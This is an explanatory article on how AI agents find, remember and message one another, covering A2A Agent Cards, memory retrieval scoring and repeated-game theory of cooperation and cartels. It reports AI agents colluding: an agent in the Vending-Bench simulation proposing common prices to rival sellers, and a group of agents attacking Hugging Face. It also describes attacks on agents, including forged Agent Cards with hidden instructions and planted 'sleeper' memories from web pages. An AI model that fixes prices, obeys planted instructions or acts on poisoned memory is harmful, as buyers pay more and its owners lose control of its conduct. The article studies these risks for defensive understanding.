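# Social relationships among AI agents: how agents find, remember and talk to one another, and when they collude

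## What it means for AI agents to know one another

AI agents are autonomous programs, and two of them have a social relationship when they interact repeatedly and each treats the other according to a record of their earlier dealings. The programs run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the first years of the chatbot boom, these models dealt mostly with people, one conversation at a time. Developers have since given them tools, longer tasks and notes that last from one day to the next, so the same two programs can now meet repeatedly. Researchers want to know when such contact helps the programs do useful work, and when it helps them break rules or raise prices in ways that harm others.

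### Agents and their memory

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and can act and send messages without a person prompting each step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through one of its tools, observes the outcome, and starts again. The model itself can only produce output such as text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that output into actions like running a search or sending an email, and passes the results back to the model as input. While a simple chatbot stops after answering a question, an agent booking a venue can write to several hotels, wait for the replies and write again.

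Many agents can run on the same model at once. Each copy of the model has its own input and behaves as a distinct entity, so two agents on the same model may share only their training. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 rarely connected agents on purpose, though agents working for different employees could encounter one another through shared documents, calendars or code.

What an agent remembers from one meeting to the next depends on where its records are stored. A model's general knowledge comes from training, and ordinary conversations don't change it. Everything it knows about the present conversation must be in its context window, the text it can take in at one time. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes its Messages interface for developers as stateless, meaning that the developer's program normally sends the whole conversation again with every request.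 The developer can make up Claude's earlier replies, and the model will continue from them. Anthropic is testing a feature that stores the conversation between requests, but a stored thread expires five minutes after its last use.

A model without saved records cannot recognise a partner it has dealt with before, even one from yesterday. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic describing the same problem in long-running agents, where each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". Such an agent can repeatedly fall for the same broken promise, and it has no way to return a favour.

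Context windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in early GPT models to 200,000 and more, but according to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), larger windows do not solve this problem. They hold more of the current session but store nothing for the next one, and they do not pick out the relevant lines from months of history. A second survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), adds that models sometimes fail to use a fact even when it is in the window.

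The remedy is persistent memory, meaning records that an agent keeps outside a single session and reads again later. A plain text file is enough. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that unsaved working notes disappear when the context window resets, so the agent has to save the record before then. An agent's interaction history with another agent is the part of this memory that covers their past dealings.

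*How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) simulates agents that move about and choose whether to cooperate with whoever is near. Before each choice, the program adds to the model's input a short list of the agent's past encounters with each neighbour, newest first. Each entry records when the two met, what each of them did, and what payoff the agent got. The program keeps the list even when the neighbour moves out of range. The list lets the model retaliate against a neighbour that cheated or go on cooperating with one that did not. If the list length is set to zero, the model decides on the present situation alone. Saying that an agent "remembers" a partner therefore means that a program puts text about the partner in the model's input, and that this text changes the model's output.

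Some designs store judgements as well as events. Each agent in *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for long simulations, has a log of what happened, a diary, and a separate file on every other agent with labels for alliance, conflict and level of trust. The labels mean an agent doesn't have to work out each relationship afresh, but it may also keep a wrong judgement even after events that should have corrected it. According to *Memory as Asset* (2026), most memory designs keep an agent's records private to that agent, so two agents can remember the same deal differently.

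### Finding, talking and remembering

Social life among agents consists of finding a partner, talking to it and remembering it. An invented example shows why a relationship needs all three.

Suppose a bakery runs an agent that buys flour, and a mill runs an agent that sells it. The bakery's agent finds the mill in a contact directory (a list of agents and how to reach them) and sends it an order. The mill's agent promises delivery on Thursday, but the flour comes on Saturday. The bakery's agent records the delay, and the mill's agent records that the bakery paid at once. A month later the bakery's agent orders again and asks for delivery on Tuesday, because it needs the flour by Thursday. The mill's agent agrees and offers credit. Each agent now treats the other differently from how it would treat a newcomer.

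Without the notes, the second order goes the same way as the first, and the flour is late again. If the two agents cannot exchange messages, the bakery's agent has a record of the delay but cannot ask for an earlier date. If the mill's agent moves to an address that no directory lists, the bakery's agent cannot find it, and both sets of notes go unused. Finding an agent also includes recognising it, because the bakery's agent needs some sign that the seller answering in the second month is the one that was late in the first.

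A real gathering in 2026 had the first two parts, but possibly not the third. The Indian Express reported on a New York dinner for 22 technology founders and investors, during which 14 of their agents talked in an online chatroom. The organiser, Dorothy Chang, limited the chat to 30 minutes. One agent, Rhea, invited others onto its podcast and offered to "follow up after the room". The agents would remain at most passing acquaintances unless a later contact drew on a record of that evening.

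A relationship between two agents is repeated contact in which each one's conduct depends on what it remembers of the other. This definition doesn't depend on whether agents have feelings. When Rhea's owner asked whether the agent had enjoyed the party, Rhea answered that it was "the best 30 minutes of my job so far". A model trained on human writing can produce that sentence whether or not it felt any enjoyment. Reid and colleagues likewise use words such as "negotiating" and "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying human-like understanding or intent. Some critics would go further and drop the human vocabulary. Adam Pryor, a consultant quoted in The Indian Express, thinks that crediting these systems with too much agency leads people to hand over their own judgement.

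Defining the word by conduct lets a researcher test it. The researcher can delete the mill agent's notes on the bakery and see whether its next offer changes. If it does not, the mill's side of the relationship was missing, however warm the messages were. Contact is easier to count than dependence on memory, and some studies begin there. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) defines a sustained dyad as a pair of agents that has stayed in contact for seven consecutive hours. That threshold establishes that a tie lasts, but not by itself that either agent is drawing on its notes.

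### Coordination, collusion and tacit collusion

Coordination means that agents fit their actions to one another, whether or not anyone is harmed. Two agents translating a long manual might divide the chapters between them and agree on a shared list of technical terms. Most of what people hope groups of agents will do is coordination like this.

Agents can fail to coordinate even when they have the same goal. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to move right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to move left, following the Indian convention. Paired in simulated traffic, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Either rule works if everybody follows it, but these models failed because they had no earlier interactions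 from which to learn each other's rule and no chance to agree on one.

Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents but breaks the rules or harms the people they should serve. The standard case is two sellers who agree on a price. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a case that the testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026, involving Claude Opus 4.6 in a business simulation called Vending-Bench. The agent proposed common price levels to rival sellers and later wrote in its private reasoning that "my pricing coordination worked". A seller's owner may be happy with such a result, but the buyers pay more.

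Definitions of collusion differ on whether it must be secret. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines it as secret collaboration that gets around the rules or aims of a system's designer. Secrecy is an awkward test for agents, because researchers can often read every message, and price-fixing costs buyers the same whether or not it is secret. A better test is who loses from the arrangement.

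Tacit collusion is collusion without any stated agreement. For example, the pricing agents of two petrol stations might never communicate but check each other's prices every hour. If each immediately matches the other's price cuts, cutting prices wins no customers, and eventually both keep their prices high. Something similar may have happened in Germany, where many petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues take these figures as strong evidence of collusion. The algorithms were pricing software, not language-model agents.

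Tacit collusion depends on memory by definition. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) formally defines it by two conditions. The agents' joint payoff must exceed what they would get under competition, and no agent can gain by departing from the pattern while the others keep to their strategies, because those strategies respond to its past actions. A seller with no access to yesterday's prices cannot respond to yesterday's price cut, so it cannot provide the deterrent that the second condition requires.

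Equal high prices are weak evidence by themselves. Hammond and colleagues note that two AI systems can make similar decisions because of a common cause, and two agents on the same model might well choose the same price without either observing the other. The line between tacit and open collusion is also unclear. In the experiment that accompanies the formal definition, three selling agents are not told to coordinate, but they can broadcast non-binding messages to one another. An economist who uses "tacit" only for collusion without communication would not use the word there.

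The distinction matters in law, which often tolerates tacit collusion among human firms. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that this tolerance rests on the assumption that people find it hard to keep prices up without talking. If AI agents can do so easily, the reason for the tolerance no longer holds. Whether the argument applies therefore depends on evidence of how easily agents can keep prices up this way.

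### Kinds of evidence

Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, offers the most general results. Its models of repeated games identify conditions under which collusion is an equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing only its own behavior. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) states that these results hold for self-interested agents, as the theory assumes players to be. But a language model's behavior comes from its training and instructions, and it may not pursue a payoff consistently.

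Controlled experiments use real models and change one thing at a time, such as the length of the interaction history, so they can show that memory caused a difference. To isolate causes this way, researchers limit the experiment to a few agents with few options. Critics object that the collusion they find is a product of that simplicity and might not last in a market with many firms or fast-changing conditions. Studies of friendship have a similar problem. Alisch and colleagues observe that most network experiments give each agent a list of candidate partners, so the resulting ties depend on the list as well as on the agents' choices.

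Simulated societies loosen these restrictions and let dozens of agents talk as they like. Their usual weakness is that researchers run them only once. A model's output varies from run to run, and one different remark early on can send two agents to different partners, so researchers can't tell from a single run whether a pattern is regular or accidental. For this reason, Alisch and colleagues, who ran their own society ten times, call most published findings from such simulations anecdotal.

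Public platforms show what agents do outside the laboratory, but observers cannot be sure who is an agent. Moltbook is a message board for AI agents, yet the security company Wiz, in the title of an analysis cited by Reid and colleagues, calls it a social network "any human can control". Undeclared agents can also use websites built for people, and the puzzles meant to keep them out are becoming less effective. The AI Village avoids part of this problem because its organisers set up the agents themselves. It has 27 agents, which run eight hours a day with memory files and a group chat. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the Village as an outside observer and describes it as closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment. The agents' goals change every one to three weeks, so it is hard to tell what caused a change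 in how they deal with one another.

In investigated incidents, such as the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a large group of OpenAI agents, the harm was real and investigators could read what the agents wrote to one another. But each incident is a single case, and nobody can rerun it with the agents' memory or message channel removed. The sample is also skewed, because agents that cooperate quietly and well give no one a reason to investigate, and Reid and colleagues find that organisations systematically keep what they learn from incidents to themselves.

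## How system designs let agents find, contact and remember each other

Specifications and product documentation describe how software should behave, so they are good evidence of which relationships a design permits but not of what agents do in practice. A central standard for agents that belong to different firms is Agent2Agent, or A2A. Google published it in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026. More than 150 organisations support the protocol, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026).

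### The Agent Card

An Agent Card is a file that an agent's owner uses to describe it to other agents. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires eight entries: a name, a description, a version number, the addresses where the agent takes messages, the optional features it supports, the kinds of input it accepts, the kinds of output it produces, and a list of skills. Each skill has a name, a description and some keywords, and may include sample requests. Optional entries cover the firm behind the agent and how callers can prove who they are. The flour mill from the earlier example might list a skill called "wholesale orders" with the keywords "rye" and "delivery".

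The owner puts the card in a fixed place on its own website, as a file called agent-card.json in a folder called .well-known, so the bakery's agent needs only the mill's domain name to fetch it. The agent reads the listed skills to judge whether the mill can do the job. Then it goes down the list of addresses, which the mill has put in order of preference, and picks the first whose technical format it supports. The bakery's agent gets any password or access token it needs separately and sends its first message. The mill can also keep an extended card that shows more skills to callers that have proved their identity, such as regular customers.

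The format doesn't define what a skill means. A skill consists only of names, keywords and examples, so matching a task to an agent requires either a language model's judgement or a table that a developer writes. Ghumare calls the examples on a card "closer to product copy than to documentation".

Support for the protocol far exceeds its public use. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, requested a card from every web host in a catalogue of companies that offer services to other programs. Of the 22,341 hosts, 20,185 answered, and 65 of those, about one in 310, served a card. Fifteen of the cards were available only at an address dropped from the protocol in 2025, which current clients don't check. The survey couldn't reach agents on companies' internal networks, so it gives little evidence about use inside firms.

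Lane also reports that only 10 of the 65 cards pass every check against version 1.0, but that figure is doubtful because the checks appear to fit the older version 0.3. Lane fails cards for listing their addresses under "supportedInterfaces", the name version 1.0 requires, and for lacking a single main address, which version 1.0 no longer has. Some of the failed cards may therefore be correct. Other faults are real under version 1.0 too, such as the failure of 12 cards to put their skills in a list.

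Even a correct card may not lead to an agent that other agents can talk to. The cards of the software company Pydantic and the concert-recording archive Phish.in point to servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard that connects agents to tools. Lane concludes that such firms want a standard way to describe their services to agents and care less about A2A.

### Registries

In A2A, an agent that doesn't know the mill's domain name can look for its card in a registry, a searchable collection of cards. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes how owners register their cards and other agents search by skill, keyword or provider. A registry can also give a fuller card to a known partner than to an anonymous caller.

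Each registry sets its own rules, because A2A standardises neither registration nor search. Ghumare (2026), in the second part of *A2A v1.0*, lists the lack of a standard registry among the protocol's remaining gaps and expects firms with many agents to build or buy their own index. Engineers are working on parts of the problem. *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, from specification.website, describes a draft scheme in which a domain publishes one catalogue of all its agents and tool servers, which a registry can collect in a single fetch. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a proposal for an internet standard), distinguishes between discovery before a task begins, for instance by reading a file at startup, and discovery during a task, when the agent detects that it needs help.

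When an agent finds its partner affects whether a relationship can form. A2A lets a developer write the mill agent's card into the bakery agent's settings. The two agents then deal with each other on every order, because a person chose the partner. An agent that searches a registry whenever flour runs low may find a different mill each time, leaving its notes on the previous one unused. Whoever ranks the search results influences which agents become acquainted.

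### Contacts by mutual consent

A public card lets strangers contact the mill, but other systems require agreement before two agents can talk. Band's *Contacts & Discovery*, part of Thenvoi's product documentation, describes such a scheme for agents that belong to different organisations.

Every agent has a handle that combines its owner's name with its own, such as @mill/sales, so anyone who sees the handle knows whose agent it is. The bakery's agent sends a contact request to that handle. The request stays pending until the mill approves it, rejects it or lets it expire. Approval lets each agent contact the other, and either party can revoke the contact at any time with immediate effect. Agents with the same owner don't need to send requests because they can already see each other, and people who join the same organisation become contacts automatically.

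A setting determines who consents for the mill. The owner can decide by hand, or a developer can write code that decides. Band can also send the request as a message to the agent's own language model, which decides whether to accept. This last option saves the owner work, but a persuasive stranger might talk the model into accepting.

Unify, which makes an AI assistant, has a stricter default, although its contacts are people rather than agents. Replies to an unknown sender are switched off at first, and the assistant cannot message that person until they pass vetting, "whoever asks". Each contact also has a response policy that covers tone, topics to avoid and when to involve a human. Both companies are describing their own products and give no test results.

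Removing a contact closes the channel between two agents but does not delete what they remember about each other, which takes a separate operation. If a mill removes a bakery from its contacts after a quarrel and later accepts it again, the bakery's agent may still have its old notes, including the ones that caused the quarrel.

### Direct messages, rooms, feeds and boards

Channels differ in who can read a message and how long it stays available.

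When one agent sends another a direct message in A2A, the receiving agent either replies at once or opens a task, a numbered piece of work that moves through states such as "working" and "input required". Related messages and tasks can share a context identifier. If the bakery's agent includes that identifier in an October order, the mill's agent can link the order to the one from September.

Whether it will do so depends on the mill. The specification allows an agent to use the identifier to keep a conversation history, but also to delete old contexts. Each agent chooses which messages to save, and neither can see the other's memory. The document warns developers not to rely on messages for critical information, and tells them to deliver results as separate outputs called artifacts. A2A gives two agents a way to resume a conversation, but the firms must supply the memory that makes resuming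 it useful.

In a group room, several agents read the same conversation. Band's contact rules determine only who can add a participant. Once inside, any participant can message any other. If the bakery brings two competing mills into one room to compare offers, the mills' agents can talk to each other even though neither has accepted the other as a contact.

Agents can read a public feed, like the one on Moltbook, without an invitation. An agent can therefore form an opinion of another from posts that weren't meant for it, before the two have interacted.

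On a shared board, agents leave notes in a common store, and the reader need not be running when the writer posts. One of the bakery's agents might write in March that the mill delivers late, and another might act on it in May. The second agent then has an opinion of the mill without having dealt with it. *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, reports four problems that Margalit and colleagues found with shared memory: information leaks to agents that should not have it, outdated notes spread, contradictory notes persist, and the record of who wrote what is lost.

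### What agents remember, and how it comes back

The simplest memory is a full transcript, which the program feeds back to the model at the next meeting. It preserves exactly what the mill's agent promised, but also every statement the mill later took back, so the model has to work out which version holds. Long transcripts eventually outgrow the context window, so many systems replace older parts with a summary. The summary may drop a detail that matters later. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that it can also carry forward a mistaken conclusion after the evidence for it is gone.

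Other systems store separate notes and fetch only those that bear on the present situation. Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, gave a widely copied rule for choosing them, which they used for 25 characters in a simulated town. The program scores each memory on three measures:

- Recency starts at 1 and falls by a factor of 0.995 for every simulated hour since the program last retrieved the memory.
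- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 by the language model, where 1 is as mundane as brushing one's teeth and 10 as weighty as a break-up.
- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation. The program converts both texts to lists of numbers and calculates the cosine of the angle between them.

The program rescales each measure so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then adds the three with equal weight:

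score = recency + importance + relevance

The highest-scoring memories that fit go into the model's input.

Suppose the bakery's agent uses this rule with real hours and is about to reorder flour. It has one memory of a late delivery. It last retrieved this memory 30 days (720 hours) ago, and the model rated it 8 for importance. In another memory, from yesterday and rated 3, the mill's agent mentioned that the mill had switched to a new haulier. Assume that the agent's other memories range from 1 to 10 in importance and from 0 to 1 in recency, and that the relevance figures are already rescaled.

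| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mill delivered two days late | 0.995^720 = 0.027 | (8 − 1)/9 = 0.778 | 0.900 | 1.705 |
| The mill has a new haulier | 0.995^24 = 0.887 | (3 − 1)/9 = 0.222 | 0.500 | 1.609 |

The late delivery scores higher, so if the model's input has room for only one of the two memories, the agent recalls the complaint and misses the change of haulier that may have fixed the cause. But the margin is small. If the model had rated the new haulier 4 instead of 3, that memory would have scored 1.720 and come first.

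The scoring rule also lets agents hold grudges for years. A memory's recency score halves about every 138 hours, or just under six days, so after a month it contributes almost nothing. But because the rule adds the measures instead of multiplying them, age can lower a memory's total score by at most one point out of three. An agent can therefore keep retrieving an old complaint if it has a high importance rating. Each retrieval also resets the recency score, so the score stays high for a complaint that the agent recalls often.

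Park and colleagues added reflections, notes in which an agent draws conclusions from what happened. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the program gives the model the agent's latest 100 memories and prompts it for general questions they could answer. The model retrieves memories on each question and writes conclusions that cite the supporting memories. The program stores these conclusions with the other memories and retrieves them by the same rule. An agent might conclude from one late delivery that the mill is unreliable, and later retrieve that conclusion without the memory of the delivery.

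An agent can record how much it trusts each partner separately from its general notes, much as the agents in *Emergence World* keep a file on each acquaintance. Liu's *kith*, a small open-source library at an early stage, logs what each partner promised and did, and calculates trust, reliability and sentiment scores from the log. Older observations gradually count for less, and developers can see which observations led to a score. In the library's sample code, a planning agent adds a verification step if a partner's reliability falls below 0.4.

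Liu tested the idea in a simulation where a planner delegates work to 20 workers whose reliability varies and is hidden from the planner. The planner averaged 100.6 failures without memory and 25.2 with the trust record. Repeat failures with the same workers fell by 82%. The simulation uses no language models, so it shows that a planner which acts on such a record avoids bad workers, but not whether a language model would read the record properly and act on it. A record like this could also help an agent stick to a price agreement, since the agent could see which partners kept to theirs.

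### One pair of agents, from first search to second order

On 1 September the bakery's agent searches a registry for flour and gets back a card that looks like the mill's but may be fake. Ghumare, citing the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes cards that copy a trusted agent's details but lead somewhere else, and cards whose descriptions contain hidden instructions for the model that reads them.

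A2A uses digital signatures to detect altered cards. The mill puts its card into a standard form and signs it with a secret key. The bakery's agent checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the address. According to *card signing*, from the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, the client checks every card it receives, even a saved copy or one from a registry, once a developer supplies a verifier. The A2A protocol makes signing optional for owners and only recommends that readers check signatures. Lane's survey does not report how many cards are signed.

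A valid signature shows that the card was signed by whoever holds the key, but a fraudster can sign a card too. The bakery still has to decide whether to buy from the organisation that signed it.

The bakery orders flour, it arrives two days late, and both agents save notes. At the end of September, a message arrives from an agent that claims to be the mill's. A2A requires a server to authenticate every request and recommends that clients check the server's certificate, which is how websites usually prove their identity. These checks stop a stranger who has only the mill's name, but not a thief with its stolen credentials.

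Even a sound identity check won't protect the bakery if its program files notes under whatever name the caller gives, because an impostor using the mill's name would inherit the mill's history and good standing. For this reason, *kith* takes a partner's identity from the surrounding program and never from the language model. The notes can mislead even when the identity is correct, because the mill may have replaced the model behind its handle, in which case they describe the conduct of a different model.

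Meanwhile the bakery's agent has been asking other mills for quotes. In September the mill had offered it an 8% discount in confidence. The retrieval rule brings back its note about that offer because the note is highly relevant to any conversation about flour prices, and the score doesn't account for who the agent is talking to. The model may then repeat the offer to one of the mill's competitors.

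The protocol protects stored records better than conversation. Under the specification, the mill's server should respond to a request for another customer's order as if the order did not exist. No such rule can control what a model writes once a secret is in its context window. *kith* tries to keep secrets out of the context window by attaching a limit to each memory and checking the limit before anything reads that memory.

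Researchers have begun to measure how well such limits work, and the Agentic AI Foundation summarises several of their preprints. GateMem, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, has 91 episodes with several parties in medical, office, educational and household settings. It tests whether a memory system gives useful answers, keeps information from people who should not have it, and forgets on request. None of the approaches did well on all three. Margalit and colleagues tested only one product, a live service they had developed themselves. The separation between customers held, but a narrower check on what an individual agent could see initially failed on one route, and they found the gap only by testing.

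On 1 October the bakery's agent prepares its second order and recalls the late delivery. If the mill's new haulier is reliable, that delivery is no longer a good guide, although nobody has contradicted the memory. The STALE benchmark tests this kind of case, where later events make a memory out of date without explicitly contradicting it. Across 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions, the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right. Models also sometimes recognised that a fact was outdated but failed to act on the change. The bakery's agent might correctly report that the mill has a new haulier and still ask for delivery two days early. Newer models may do better, but the test shows that a model can have the right information and still make the wrong decision.

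The agent may also hold a memory that somebody planted. Suppose that in mid-September it read a web page written to make it save a false note that the mill had closed. By October the page is no longer in its context window, and when the agent retrieves the note, it looks like any other memory. Pulipaka and colleagues call this sleeper memory poisoning. Gao and colleagues collected 1,227 hand-checked cases of planted memories across three types of memory system. They found that defences which inspect a note only when the agent saves it are weak, because notes that look harmless on their own can do damage together.

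Dash and colleagues found that agents which saved and retrieved memories more readily were easier to exploit. The preprints concern memory in general and don't follow pairs of trading partners, but the same risk applies, because a false entry can do more harm to an agent that relies more on its history with a partner. Recording the source of each note limits the damage. If the bakery's agent can see that the news of the closure came from an unknown web page, it can check by writing to the mill's verified address.

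## What repeated-game theory predicts when agents remember partners

An agent that remembers a partner can make its next move depend on the partner's last one. Economists and biologists worked out the consequences long before language models existed, using repeated games, in which players face the same choice many times and can react to earlier rounds.

### When retaliation makes cooperation pay

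The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose in each deal the mill can send good flour or pass off poor flour as good, and the bakery can pay in full or invent an excuse to pay less. Dealing honestly is called cooperating, and cheating is called defecting. The table gives the bakery's payoff first and the mill's second.

| | Mill cooperates | Mill defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
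| Bakery defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists write T for the temptation to cheat a cooperating partner (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3) and P for the punishment of mutual defection (1). In a single deal, defecting is better whatever the other side does. A defector gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. So both sides defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3.

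Repetition can change this if the players retaliate. Under the harshest rule, grim trigger, an agent cooperates until its partner defects once and then defects in every later deal. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight of the next deal relative to the present one, so that the deal after next has weight δ², and so on. If the mill follows grim trigger, a bakery that always cooperates earns

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

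A bakery that cheats gets T once and P from then on:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating pays at least as well if the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

For the payoffs in the table, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.6, cooperation is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5. At δ = 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7.

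The threat of retaliation must also be credible. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) require that retaliation hurts the cheat enough to deter cheating and that the other players want to carry it out when the time comes. Grim trigger meets the second condition because a player that expects its partner to defect gains nothing by cooperating alone.

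δ is lower when money loses value over time and when the partners might not meet again. An interest rate of r per period, on its own, gives δ = 1/(1 + r). If interest is negligible and each deal has a 50% chance of leading to another, δ is 0.5 and the partners make two deals on average, which is just enough for the bakery and the mill to cooperate.

The formula has no term for memory, but without memory the mill could not retaliate, and cooperation would not be worthwhile at any value of δ. Grim trigger requires an agent to remember only whether each partner has ever defected, but that record must be accurate. If the bakery's agent mistakes a lorry breakdown for cheating, grim trigger permanently ends a good relationship. Tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move, lets cooperation resume, although two agents using it can keep punishing each other for a long time after one mistake.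 *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* reports that somewhat more forgiving rules do even better.

Cooperation also depends on the two sides not knowing which deal will be their last. Suppose a contract covers exactly ten deliveries and both sides know they will never deal again. On the tenth, neither has anything to lose by cheating, so both cheat. Since both can foresee this, behaving well on the ninth won't change what happens on the tenth, so they cheat on the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier delivery, back to the first. It holds for any known number of deals if both sides reason perfectly and each knows that the other does. An uncertain end avoids the problem because every deal might lead to another.

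An agent that knows its owner will retire it on Friday has no future business to protect, like the mill on the tenth delivery. Its owner may still have a reason to protect the agent's reputation if a successor will take over its name and customers. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites a model by the economist Tadelis in which a player that leaves can privately sell its name, and so has a reason to protect that name until it leaves.

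### How the same reasoning supports a cartel

In a cartel, sellers keep prices high together. Suppose n mills sell identical flour at the same cost, and a high price would bring them a total profit of π per period. Each mill that keeps to the price earns π/n. A mill that undercuts the others slightly takes all of π for one period, after which everyone sells at cost and earns nothing. Here T is π, R is π/n and P is 0, so the retaliation formula becomes

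δ ≥ (π − π/n)/π = 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. The mills are "cooperating" in the same technical sense as the honest bakery and mill, because the buyers who pay the higher prices are not players in the game.

The threshold also depends on how quickly rivals can respond. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if two firms fix their prices for k periods at a time, δ for one period must be at least 0.5^(1/k). Two mills that revise prices monthly need a monthly δ of at least 0.5, but if they revise prices once a year they need 0.944, because a cheat keeps its gains for twelve months before its rival can react. The American government has used the same logic to discourage collusion by buying vaccines in bulk, since larger, less frequent contracts make undercutting more profitable and delay the punishment. Software that changes prices within minutes makes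 collusion easier to sustain because rivals can punish undercutting sooner.

With daily price changes and interest of 5% a year, δ is high enough that the cartel formula allows a cartel of more than 7,000 sellers, which is hard to believe. Something other than impatience evidently stops most cartels. The formula assumes that sellers see every price cut, that nobody new enters the market, and that the sellers have already settled on a price to hold.

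Ivaldi and colleagues drop two of these assumptions for a pair of sellers:

- **Entry.** If an outsider may appear in any future period and sell at cost, with probability e, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − e). At e = 0.5 it is 0.67.
- **Hidden prices.** Suppose neither seller can see the other's price, and demand disappears by bad luck with probability f in any period. A seller without customers can't tell whether its rival cheated. Even permanent retaliation then requires δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − f)), which is impossible once f exceeds 0.5.

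When sellers can't see each other's prices, they do best to start a price war after every period without sales, even if nobody cheated, and to make it just long enough to deter cheating. Such a cartel occasionally breaks down and then recovers, so an investigator who looks during a price war could mistake the cartel for healthy competition.

### Reputation among agents that have never met

Retaliation works between partners that meet again. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, studied populations where the same partners almost never meet twice. In each round, a randomly chosen donor can give up an amount c of its own payoff to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Helping raises the donor's public score, and refusing lowers it. Under this arrangement, which biologists call indirect reciprocity, the donor expects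 no return from the recipient, but others may later help it because of its score.

Their simplest version has two kinds of player. Defectors never help. Discriminators help everyone except players they know to have refused the last time they were asked. If a discriminator knows a given player's record with probability q, cooperation can be stable only if

q > c/b

This is because a player who refuses to help saves c now but loses b later if the next potential donor knows of the refusal. The expected loss is qb, so helping is worthwhile only if qb is larger than c. With c = 1 and b = 3, a player must know more than a third of the records.

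Passing that threshold is not enough, because players also need to play long enough for a bad record to hurt them. Nowak and Sigmund calculate that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). In the same example, the average must exceed 11 rounds at q = 0.4, 5 at q = 0.5 and 2 when everyone knows every record.

As a group grows, each member knows less about how the others have behaved. In simulations where about ten onlookers saw each act, cooperative strategies made up, on average over time, 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100.

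Later researchers found that the scoring rule cannot keep cooperation stable when players sometimes fail to help by mistake, according to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*. The rule ignores who asked for help, so a mill that refuses credit to a known cheat loses as much standing as one that refuses an honest customer. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched for rules that keep cooperation stable despite mistakes and found eight, now known as the "leading eight", under which a player in good standing can refuse to help a cheat without losing that standing. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* describes populations that adopt any of these rules as almost fully cooperative. For agents, this favours records that include the reason for a refusal over a reliability score alone.

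### What directories and memory change

Applying these theories to contact directories and persistent memory is an inference, because none of the theorists wrote about language-model agents. A directory helps the bakery's agent find the same mill again, which raises the chance of another deal and therefore δ. Memory raises q, especially when agents share their records, because an agent's own notes cover only the partners it has met. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* similarly distinguishes people's individual memories from a group's collective memory.

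The same formulas apply to honest trade and price-fixing, so in theory better directories and better memory should make both easier.

Directories can also work against a cartel, because buyers can use them to find new sellers, and entry raises the cartel threshold. The effect probably depends on who uses the directory and for what. Mills have more trouble keeping prices high when bakeries use a directory to search for cheaper flour, but they can punish price cuts more easily when a public feed shows every mill its rivals' current prices.

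### When a cheat can change its name

A bad record does not deter anyone who can discard it. Friedman and Resnick modelled an online community whose members pair up at random to play a prisoner's dilemma with T = 2, R = 1 and P = 0. Everyone can look up what each name has done. In each period a fraction α of the members leaves for good and newcomers replace them, so a member stays with probability 1 − α, which acts like δ. With permanent names, full cooperation is an equilibrium if α is at most 0.5. This agrees with the retaliation formula, which gives a minimum δ of (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 0.5.

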